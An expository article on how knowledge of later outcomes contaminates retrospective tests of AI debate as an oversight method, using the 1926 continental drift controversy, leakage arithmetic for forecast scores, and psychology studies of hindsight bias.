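# Hindsight leakage in AI debates about historical controversies

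## How a retrospective debate test works

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a human or AI judge picks the winner. It was designed for questions that the judge could not answer alone, including questions with no known answer. Debate is hard to test on those questions because nobody can check whether the judge picked the right answer.

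Many controversies that were once unresolved have since been settled. In a retrospective debate test, a tester takes one of them, has two models debate it as things stood at a chosen past date, and scores the verdict against what people later found out. That date is called the as-of date, and everyone in the test should share its state of knowledge. But the participants come from the present, and a model's training data from the modern internet includes accounts of how the controversy ended. Hindsight leakage is any route by which knowledge from after the as-of date affects the arguments, the verdict or the test materials, and enough of it makes the test measure memory.

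### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic protocol. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point at which one side runs out of replies, without comparing every destination or even having thought of passports. This depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving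 and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical analogy, in which the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one agent can give H a proposed solution x to check, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that H accepts some statement x whatever the opponent says in reply. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P. Nobody expects real models to play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues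 present the result only as an analogy. It does show that debate is meant to help the judge get more questions right than the judge could alone, and the size of that improvement is the quantity of interest.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" measured how much debate improved a judge's accuracy. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose the pixels. Because the rest of the image was hidden, it was clear what information the judge lacked.

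Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. If judges do as well with one consultant as with two debaters, adding a second debater has not helped them.

Pixels are easy to check, but soon after *AI safety via debate* appeared, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two broader questions: does truth keep its advantage beyond statements that anyone can look up, and can people judge accurately when the debaters are more persuasive than they are? Those questions have become more pressing as AI companies hand research over to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that developers will have to train agents that research how to make AI systems do what people intend on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". It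 names scalable oversight, the family of techniques that includes debate, as one of two leading candidates for this training. Ordinary review may not be enough because, according to UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Questions with no answer key

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up, ordinary science by experiments, and mathematics by proofs. They can evaluate what he calls conceptual research only by thinking, arguing and coming to a view. His examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, and he also includes some alignment research. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work.

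Whether a question belongs in this group depends on how its answer can be checked, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't belong because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Futurism does belong because, although a forecast has a true answer, nobody can consult it when they have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

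In a settled controversy, the tester knows the answer, but the people involved at the time did not. Before the decisive evidence arrived, they had only arguments and partial evidence, much like someone judging a forecast today. Carlsmith suggests several experiments that use such cases. In one, an AI argues for the true answer and another for the false one, and the experimenter sees whether the debate leads an "initially ignorant" judge to the truth. Others need a model that has never encountered the answer, either because the developer held it out of the training data or because it emerged after the model was trained. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) calls the forecasting version "past-casting" and describes the aim as getting capable systems without "spoiling" them on later events.

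Another option when the answer is unknown is to test models without asking for it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) does this. The largest part of the index, with 60% of the weight, uses 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and a model scores well when its ratings match theirs. The remaining weight is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent and a set of multiple-choice problems in decision theory. The best model so far, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91.

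Scoring those argument ratings doesn't require knowing which position is true, so there is no historical outcome to leak. One researcher, Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, though a validation set of about 50 got four to six independent raters each. The ratings cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share. For example, a panel of American geologists rating arguments about continental drift in the 1920s might have agreed closely with one another and still been wrong.

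A retrospective test has that outside check, but it is vulnerable to leakage, and its sample is biased because it can only use questions that were eventually settled. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to find the methods of reasoning that do best on verifiable questions and then trust them on unverifiable ones. A retrospective test relies on the same assumption, but Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question. Success on old controversies in geology would be some evidence about debate on open questions in philosophy, but it is hard to say how much.

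### Continental drift, November 1926

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed continental drift at a meeting in New York. *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin, 1928) published the discussion two years later. Its contents list has fifteen papers by fourteen authors, for and against the theory, including two notes by its best-known advocate, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener.

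Wegener first presented his idea that the continents move slowly through the ocean basins, sometimes colliding and breaking apart again, at a meeting in Frankfurt in 1912, and turned it into a book in 1915 (Naomi Oreskes, *To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy*, 1999). "Was Wegener right?" is too loose a question for a debate, because he was wrong about a good deal, including how continents move: he thought they pushed through the ocean floor. The debate could instead ask whether the continents have moved thousands of kilometres relative to one another, which has a clear answer, yes.

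A debater arguing for continental drift in 1926 could cite real evidence. Rock formations and fossils matched across oceans. The usual explanation was that land bridges had once joined the continents and then sunk, but this conflicted with isostasy, the principle that light continental rock floats on denser rock and so should not sink to the ocean floor. Ancient ice sheets had also left traces in parts of the Southern Hemisphere that are now warm. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes how Wegener interpreted the Andes and Rockies, which run down the western edges of the Americas, as crumpling along the front of continents moving west.

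The debater arguing against continental drift also had evidence to use. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, found that Wegener's fit of the Americas against Europe and Africa left discrepancies of up to 1,500 miles. If Newfoundland touched Ireland and the bulge of Brazil fitted into the corner of West Africa, a gap of 1,200 miles opened between Central and South America. The southern ice was hard to reconcile with signs of warmth in the north during the same period. The forces Wegener proposed looked far too weak to move a continent.

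Continental drift seems to have been an open question in the 1920s. The American geologist Chester Longwell, who contributed a paper on physical tests of the idea, wrote in 1926 that the hypothesis "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas", which Oreskes quotes as a sign that geology was ready for a new theory. Americans nevertheless strongly rejected it, while Europeans were more receptive. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes traces the rejection to a conflict with how American geologists thought their science should proceed, and disputes the explanation, common in textbooks, that the theory was rejected because it lacked a mechanism.

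Historians disagree about the symposium as well. *American Intransigence* (2007) calls the New York meeting inconsequential next to the 1928 book, and places the final blow in 1932, with a pair of coordinated articles by Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert. It also describes the book as containing what "purported" to be the papers given at the meeting, so a test file built from the book may contain arguments that nobody made in November 1926. Schuchert's mileages may be among them, so a strict 1926 file would need an earlier source for them.

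Opinion turned in the 1960s, when the crucial evidence came from the sea floor. Continental drift then quickly won general acceptance as part of plate tectonics, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*. New ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads to either side. As the rock cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so the magnetic stripes on one side of a ridge mirror those on the other. Geologists who believed in fixed continents and permanent oceans had no comparable explanation for the stripes.

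Geologists' acceptance of continental drift had no single date. More than a hundred geologists met at Gander, Newfoundland, from 24 to 31 August 1967 to compare the two sides of the North Atlantic. The meeting report, *Geology along the North Atlantic*, gives their informal conclusion that most of the geological relations supported drift but did not prove it. The lack of a single date matters to a tester who wants to know whether a given model's training data stop before the dispute was settled, though a tester who is only scoring a verdict today can ignore it.

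### Where the outcome gets in

If a tester stages the 1926 debate with current models, knowledge of the outcome can leak in through the debaters, the judge, the case file or the designer's choices.

The debaters have read modern geology, which affects their choice of arguments and sources as well as their confidence. To answer the objection about forces, a debater for drift could say that slow convection currents in the Earth's mantle carry the continents along. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed this in 1927 and 1931, according to Krill (2011), *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, so it is an anachronism that an alert reader could strike out. But Krill also lists Osmond Fisher, who wrote about convection currents under the oceans in 1889. A debater who cited Fisher would stay within the literature of the period, so a check on dates would not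 catch the leak, even if the debater knew only from hindsight that his book was worth citing.

Hindsight enters even more directly through the judge. A model acting as judge has seen plate tectonics thousands of times in training, and a human judge learned about it at school. Forethought notes that past-casting is difficult to run on people, who have no earlier version to go back to. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) treats strong prior beliefs as a hazard for human oversight in general, since they can distort how a person weighs what an AI presents. In a retrospective test the prior belief happens to be correct, so the distortion raises the score, which makes it harder to notice.

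Participants also receive a case file, which contains a summary and documents. Krill's book is a useful source on who argued what, but it states that Wegener "argued correctly" that continents had moved, so including that passage in the case file would reveal the verdict. Subtler wording can also reveal the verdict without stating it.

The designer also knows the outcome, and chose this case from all the disputes of the 1920s. Continental drift is famous because experts rejected it and it turned out to be right. A judge who knew no geology might still guess that a tester would revive a rejected theory only if it had turned out to be right. The choice of documents raises a similar problem, which the designer can only partly control. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk about models trained only on old text, describes a "shadow of the future" on past data, because what archives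 keep depends on what later people cared about.

### What the model knows, and from when

The test's as-of date is 15 November 1926. The model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Telling the model to argue as if it were 1926 does not change its training data. If the cutoff falls after the as-of date, those data may include later information that the model should not have.

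A model's hindsight can take two forms. In answer leakage, the model knows the outcome itself. In evidence leakage, it has absorbed later information that points towards the outcome. Current models have both for continental drift, but a model whose training data stopped in 1950 could not have learned the answer, because the question was still unsettled. It could have read Holmes on convection and a 1934 account of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge as a belt of earthquakes, both of which would help the case for drift. It could also have read the American textbooks of the 1930s and 1940s, many of which were hostile to drift, so later knowledge can also push a model away from the truth.

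The same separation occurs with recent questions. If the as-of date is January, the model's cutoff is June and the matter is settled in September, the model cannot know the answer but may have five months of news that nobody had in January. A tester who checks only that the cutoff comes before the outcome will miss this later news.

### Why the judge has to be ignorant

A retrospective debate test is meant to show that debate helps a judge who does not know the answer. It does so only if the judge is more accurate after a debate than without one. A judge who already knows that the continents moved will give the right verdict without a debate, and also with one, however good or bad the debate is, so a perfect score from that judge doesn't show whether debate helps.

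This kind of leakage can also hide a real advantage of debate. The same judge would believe a consultant assigned to defend drift and reject one assigned to oppose it, so consultancy would score as well as debate.

Whether the debaters may know the answer is less clear. In the original proposal they are supposed to know more than the judge, and Carlsmith's experiment, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question with a known answer, permits it. Such a test is useful for learning whether informed debaters can lead an uninformed judge to the truth. But when a question is still open, the debaters have no answer to work back from. If the aim is to learn how debate would perform on open questions, debaters who know about the sea floor are a different and probably easier case.

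In early experiments with language models, researchers could keep the judge uninformed just by withholding a text. In one that Quanta Magazine describes, two expert models saw excerpts from a science-fiction story, and a third model judged between them without seeing the text. This method doesn't work for a historical controversy such as the one over plate tectonics if the judge has already learned the outcome in training.

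## What outcome knowledge does to a score

Hindsight leakage affects forecasting research as well as retrospective debates. In a backtest, researchers ask a model to forecast, as if from a past date, events whose outcomes are already known. If the model read about those outcomes in training, its score will overstate its forecasting skill. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how large this overstatement can be.

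Most of the theory uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives continental drift a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.81. Answering 50% to everything guarantees a score of 0.25. The theory applies to debate judges with little change, because a judge who states a probability is in effect a forecaster.

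### How later events reach the forecast

Zhang and Stadie use the term "bridge data" for text written between the as-of date and the model's training cutoff. Events in that period decide the outcome and also shape the text, so a model can pick up information about the outcome from bridge data without having seen the question. One of their examples is the question of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model with a later cutoff may have memorized the answer, but reports of rising unemployment would also help it.

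For a debate set in November 1926, the bridge data cover about a century and include earthquake maps, sea-floor surveys and every later geology textbook. A tester who searches the training data for the exact debate question will learn very little about whether the model knows the answer.

Cleaning up the case file doesn't solve this either, because the model that reads it still has the later knowledge. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that point might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative. The paper suggests treating a task as exposed to leakage if knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. By this standard, counting the sources a debater cites is probably safe, but deciding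 which debater has the stronger case or choosing the "important" passages for a case file is not.

In principle, a tester could measure the leakage by comparing the model with a twin trained identically but without the bridge data. Suppose the twin gives a probability of 40% on each of a large group of questions and is well calibrated, so 40% of the events happen. Its average Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If the bridge data settle every question and the model makes full use of them, its score falls to 0 and the backtest overstates its skill by 0.24. If the bridge data have no bearing on the questions, the model gains nothing from them. Zhang and Stadie also prove that random changes in the forecasts, unrelated to what the bridge data reveal, can only make the average score worse, so more training text does not by itself improve a score.

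The trouble is that nobody can build this twin for a model that already exists, since that would mean undoing part of its training.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the inflation

Without the twin, the tester has only the forecasts and the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie write the model's observed average loss as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the honest loss, meaning the loss the model would have had using only legitimate information, and L is the amount that leakage took off. The inflation of a backtest is the average of L over the questions that were settled before the training cutoff.

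They assume only that L is never negative and that it is zero for questions settled after the cutoff, since a model cannot have read about an outcome that came later than its training data. They don't restrict how the honest loss changes over time, and it may well change, because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, an advantage they call recency.

Under these assumptions, the scores do not determine how much leakage inflated them. A judge with an observed mean Brier score of 0.10 on old controversies might have earned the whole score by good reasoning, with no leakage. Or it might have had an honest loss of 0.25, of which leakage removed 0.15. At the extreme, it would have been confidently wrong about everything without leakage, with an honest loss of 1, of which leakage removed 0.90. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so no analysis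 of them can tell the cases apart.

The inflation can take any value from 0 to 1 − m, or 0 to 0.90 here. The upper limit follows from the fact that a Brier score cannot exceed 1, and the lower limit follows from the assumption on L. Adding questions to the test gives a more precise estimate of m, which is 0.10 here, but doesn't narrow the interval.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already proved a related result about individual forecasts. If a model saw the outcome in training, a correct forecast could come from skill or from recall, even when the prompt tells the model to use only earlier information. A wrong forecast could also be either a genuine mistake or an imitation of what people believed at the time. A judge model that rejects continental drift "as of 1926" might have judged the evidence weak, or it might be imitating American geologists of the period.

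Historical controversies are a harder case than ordinary backtests because a test built entirely from old disputes has no questions settled after the model's cutoff. A forecasting test can include such questions, which let evaluators directly measure the model's loss when it doesn't already know the outcome.

### Putting a limit on the inflation

To narrow the interval, the tester needs information from outside the test. The simplest option is a limit on how badly an honest judge could score. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%, so it seems reasonable to assume that an honest judge would do no worse. Under that assumption, the inflation in an observed score of 0.10 is at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

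*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 93 yes-or-no forecasting questions from after its training cutoff, and controlled which web pages it saw. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages. When the pages gave strong hints or revealed the answer, its score improved by 0.134, to 0.108 (lower is better). This leak came through search results, but a leak through training data has the same kind of effect on the score.

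The theorem places the inflation between 0 and 0.892 if only the 0.108 is known. Assuming an honest loss of at most 0.25 lowers the upper end to 0.142, very close to the actual 0.134, because the model was hardly better than a coin flip without leaks. El Lahib and colleagues used only questions for which the search had found at least one page that revealed the answer, so 0.134 is not a typical inflation from careless searching.

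The assumption is less safe for historical controversies. It holds for a well-calibrated judge on an unselected set of questions, because when such a judge assigns a probability of p, its expected loss is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. But a tester who picks famous disputes is likely to pick some in which the experts turned out to be wrong, and an honest judge who followed the experts would have been wrong too.

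Continental drift is that kind of case. Suppose an honest judge in 1926, impressed by the American objections, gave drift a 10% chance. That number is invented, but it doesn't seem unfair to American geologists' views at the time. The judge's loss would be 0.81, more than three times the loss from a 50% forecast.

A few cases like this can push a whole test over the limit. Suppose an honest judge always gives 80% to the view most experts held at the time. It loses 0.04 when the experts were right and 0.64 when they were wrong. If they were wrong in half of the cases, its average loss is 0.34. An observed score of 0.10 would then be inflated by 0.24, well above the supposed maximum of 0.15. In this example, the limit fails whenever the experts were wrong in more than 35% of the cases.

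### Partial knowledge is worth more than it looks

So far the leakage has been a single number taken off the loss. Zhang and Stadie also propose a simple model of how it gets there, which they call convex pull. Later knowledge moves the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

When w = 1, the model has memorised the outcome and uses it fully, which is answer leakage. Evidence leakage gives a w between 0 and 1.

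Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4, the event happened, and w is 0.5. The forecast moves halfway from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.7. The loss falls from (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Full knowledge of the outcome would reduce the loss to 0, so moving halfway removes 0.27 of a possible 0.36, or 75%.

The same thing happens whatever the honest forecast was. Moving a fraction w towards the truth leaves an error 1 − w times as large, and squaring the error leaves a loss (1 − w)² times as large. The share of the honest loss that the model saves is therefore

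1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

The squared error already falls by 51% at w = 0.3, and by 19% at w = 0.1, nearly twice w. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so the first step towards the truth reduces the score the most. A vague inclination towards the right side, picked up from a century of later writing, would distort the score a great deal, even if the judge didn't remember that plate tectonics won.

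How much leakage reduces the loss also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If an honest judge would have given 90% to something that turned out to be true, its loss would have been only 0.01, so even perfect recall can't reduce it by more than that. If it would have given 10%, as in the invented example for drift, the loss would have been 0.81, and w = 0.5 reduces it by about 0.61. Leakage therefore has the most effect on questions where the outcome was a surprise and the training data covered it thoroughly. If a tester reports only that a model "knows" 20% of the outcomes in a test, readers can't tell much about the damage to the score, because that depends on which outcomes the model knows.

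This model of leakage could be wrong. Its formula is not very restrictive, because any forecast between the honest one and the outcome fits it for some value of w. Using the same w for every question is a stronger assumption. When Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes in a model's training data, a constant w predicted too much inflation on the hardest questions, so the 0.61 for drift is better read as a high estimate than a typical one. They suggest thinking of w as a product of three things: whether the model learned the relevant fact, whether it uses that fact, and whether the fact is the answer or only evidence for it. The scores don't measure these three things separately.

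The formula w(2 − w) applies only to squared error. Many judges just name a winner, and a small pull can then change the verdict or have no effect on it. A judge that picks whichever side it considers more likely will be wrong if it gives the truth a 40% chance without leakage. Any w above one sixth lifts that forecast past 50% and makes the verdict right. A forecast of 10% without leakage needs a w above four ninths. A judge that already favored the right side gives the same verdict with or without leakage.

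### When later knowledge misleads

Both the interval and the convex-pull formula assume that leaked knowledge never makes a forecast worse. That is plausible for answer leakage, since a model that uses a memorized outcome will move its forecast towards it, but much less plausible for evidence leakage.

A model from 1950 would have read American textbooks hostile to drift. If they lowered its forecast for drift from 0.4 to 0.25, its loss would rise from 0.36 to 0.56. In the formula, this change in the forecast is a w of −0.25. The backtest would then make the model look worse than it is. Without the assumption that leakage only helps, the interval for a judge with an observed score of 0.10 runs from −0.10 to 0.90.

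Forecasting studies show some signs of this. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, the model did slightly worse when given only pages that directly revealed the answer (0.129) than when also given pages with strong hints (0.108). They attribute this to the model giving too much weight to a single misleading or misread passage when it had nothing to check it against. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which forecasts based on news headlines improved when the company names were removed, even for periods covered by the training data. One reading is that distraction from the model's general knowledge of the companies hurt the forecasts more than its knowledge of the future helped them.

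Leaked outcomes can also affect questions whose answers the model never saw, an effect Zhang and Stadie call spillover. A judge that has read many stories about ridiculed scientists who were later vindicated might start to favour outsiders. It would then be more likely to judge Wegener correctly, but also more likely to accept a theory that deserved to be rejected. An average over many questions can hide both effects, because the gains and losses partly cancel.

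### What leakage does to the measured benefit of debate

Leakage can affect a judge's accuracy with debate and without it by different amounts. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a judge that doesn't remember the outcomes is right 55% of the time without a debate and 70% of the time after one, a true gain of 15 percentage points. If the judge instead remembers the answers to a share k of the questions and judges the rest as before, an accuracy of p₀ rises to (1 − k)p₀ + k. Zhang and Stadie use the same formula for tasks that a model either solves or fails, with p₀ as the chance of success without recall. With k = 0.5, accuracy rises to 77.5% without debate and 85% with it, so the measured gain halves to 7.5 points. In general, the measured gain is (1 − k) times the true gain, because debate cannot improve an answer the judge already remembers.

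A smaller gain is also harder to detect. With these numbers, and a different set of questions for each condition, the tester would need about two and a half times as many questions to detect it with the same confidence.

Leakage in the debaters causes the opposite error, making the gain from debate look too large. Suppose the judge knows nothing about the outcome, but the debater on the true side can draw on later evidence, or on later knowledge of which old evidence was worth citing. If this raises the judge's accuracy after a debate from 70% to 80%, while accuracy without a debate is still 55%, the measured gain is 25 points, 10 more than debate would have delivered at the time.

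| Who has later knowledge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Judge, on half of the questions | 77.5% | 85% | 7.5 points |
| Debater on the true side | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| That debater, and the judge on 40% of the questions | 73% | 88% | 15 points |

In the last row, two leaks cancel exactly, so the tester gets the correct gain even though the test is badly contaminated.

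*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes a broader version of the debater problem, the "weak baseline problem". In a reading test where only the debaters can see the text, a judge who hears a debate has more information than one who doesn't, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than the debate format. Passing on that information is at least part of the debaters' job in a reading test, but the problem is worse in a retrospective test because some of the information did not exist at the as-of date.

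Later evidence can still inflate debate's advantage when the comparison is with consultancy instead of an unaided judge. A debate always has someone arguing for the true answer, but a consultant argues for it only about half the time if the tester assigns sides at random. Suppose judges are right after 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies, and that later evidence adds 10 percentage points whenever someone is arguing for the true answer. Accuracy then rises to 80% for debate but only 65% for consultancy, so debate's apparent advantage grows from 10 points to 15.

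One questionable assumption behind these examples is that hindsight helps only the true side. A debater arguing against drift could also use it, by focusing on the parts of Wegener's theory that later geologists also rejected. If that lowered accuracy after a debate from 70% to 62%, the measured gain would shrink from 15 points to 7.

The other assumption is that the judge remembers the same share of answers with and without a debate. But a long exchange full of names and technical details may remind the judge of something that a bare question did not. Suppose the judge recalls 30% of the answers unaided and 50% after a debate, and the debate has no other effect, so honest accuracy stays at 55%. Measured accuracy still rises from 68.5% to 77.5%. The tester would record a 9-point benefit from the debate, even though it only helped the judge remember more answers.

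If the tester assumes that recall is the same in both conditions and that the debaters are clean, the scores put some limits on the true gain. The second row of the table shows 77.5% accuracy unaided and a measured gain of 7.5 points. If the judge recalled nothing, the true gain is 7.5 points. If an honest judge would do at least as well as a coin flip, the recalled share is at most 55%, and the true gain is at most 7.5 ÷ 0.45, or about 16.7 points. But the coin-flip assumption failed for continental drift. If the experts' mistakes would have left an honest judge with only 30% accuracy on these questions, the same scores imply a recalled share of about 68% and a true gain of about 23 points.

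## Hindsight bias in human judges

People also bring later knowledge to a retrospective debate test. A human judge who learned plate tectonics at school can try to assess the 1926 arguments as though the question were still open, but will probably overestimate how predictable the answer was. This error, called hindsight bias, is easier to measure than leakage in a language model because an experimenter can randomly assign people to groups and tell only some of them the outcome. Nobody can build an otherwise identical copy of an existing model that lacks the later knowledge.

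### Four endings to the same war

Fischhoff did this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, using passages of about 150 words. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their troops suffered from the heat and cold. Readers assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes.

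One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which stated one of the outcomes as fact. Since each group got a different outcome, three of the four were misinformed. Fischhoff asked everyone to judge the probabilities in the light of the passage. These are the average answers of one set of students in Jerusalem:

| Outcome | Probability from readers who knew no outcome | Probability from readers who believed it had happened |
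|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British actually won. Because the false endings also raised the probabilities, the effect can't be explained by readers remembering the war or working out the right answer from the passage.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than other readers did. The rise averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Only 2.1% of readers gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%. The odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for a test that uses cases like continental drift,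 where the answer surprised the experts.

We can use the convex-pull formula from the previous section to estimate how this would affect a score. Four probabilities that add up to 100% average 25%, which is 75 points below certainty. A rise of 10.8 points covers about 14% of that distance, and w = 0.14 reduces the squared error by about 26%. The estimate is rough because it treats group averages as if they came from a single judge.

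Believing they knew the outcome also changed which facts readers thought were important. Readers rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In one version, the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses got 5.78 from readers who believed the British had won, 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 from those who knew no outcome. Debate judges and people who select documents for a case file have to make the same kind of judgment about relevance.

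### Answering as if they did not know

Some of the increase could be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge may reasonably put the Gurkhas' chance of winning above 50%, because the outcome is evidence about how such wars tend to go.

That defence doesn't work for Fischhoff's second experiment. In it, 80 students read the passages with an outcome attached and were told to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher average probability than readers who knew no outcome. The average rise was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points without the instruction. For the near-riot in Atlanta, readers who knew no outcome gave the real one a probability of 11.3%, while those trying to ignore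 it gave it 24.6%.

The results for the Gurkha war were weaker. Readers who were trying to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% for readers who knew no outcome. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error. He also reused the uninformed groups from the first experiment instead of assigning people to both conditions at the same time, so differences between the groups of students could have affected the comparison.

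In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' foresight by an average of 8.7 points. Asking a debate judge to imagine how a geologist would have voted in 1926 is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had given probabilities for events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When these people tried to recall their probabilities two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

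### Judging a study after seeing its result

A war is only loosely analogous to a scientific dispute. The closest human parallel comes from a 1977 paper by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge research once they know the results. They were interested in the common complaint that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it.

Everyone in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments read how a study was designed. Some participants then saw its result, while others considered the result only as a possibility. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), report that the participants who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to occur again if someone repeated the study. Someone assessing the 1926 case for continental drift has a similar task, because they must judge how strongly the evidence of the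 time pointed to a result they already know. But the participants in these experiments didn't hear two opponents argue about the result.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues closely repeated the experiments from both papers. They report effect sizes as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. They found d = 0.60 with 890 participants in the experiment where people must answer as if they did not know the outcome, and d = 0.40 with 608 participants in the one where people judge scientific studies. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will give a higher answer than someone who doesn't about 66% of the time when d is 0.60 and 61% of the time when it is 0.40, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

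FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper, of which only Chen and colleagues' succeeded. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. An exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. The other failed attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also combined the replication with questions about depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be fully independent.

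FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only the successful replication of the 1977 paper. Munnich and colleagues ran a related experiment, with 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students, and found little evidence of the bias. Hindsight bias probably affects judgments of research, but a tester should not assume that 10.8 points, or any other fixed number, applies to new judges and cases.

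### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias is a mistake about how predictable an outcome was, whereas outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey described in 1988, is a mistake about how good a decision was. Nakayashiki explains in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) that people who show outcome bias rate a choice by its result, when they should rate it by what the chooser could have known. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that nine in ten patients survive, and the patient dies. Someone who now thinks the death was foreseeable shows hindsight bias. A person who accepts that it was unlikely, but thinks less of the recommendation because the patient died, shows outcome bias.

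Hindsight bias and outcome bias could each distort a debate verdict, depending on what the judge has to decide. Hindsight bias is the main problem if the judge must estimate how probable continental drift was on the evidence of 1926, while outcome bias matters more if the judge must decide who argued better. A judge could believe that drift looked unlikely in 1926 and still give the debate to its defender because that side turned out to be right. Most debate protocols ask the judge to pick a winner, so outcome bias is the more direct threat to a verdict on the arguments.

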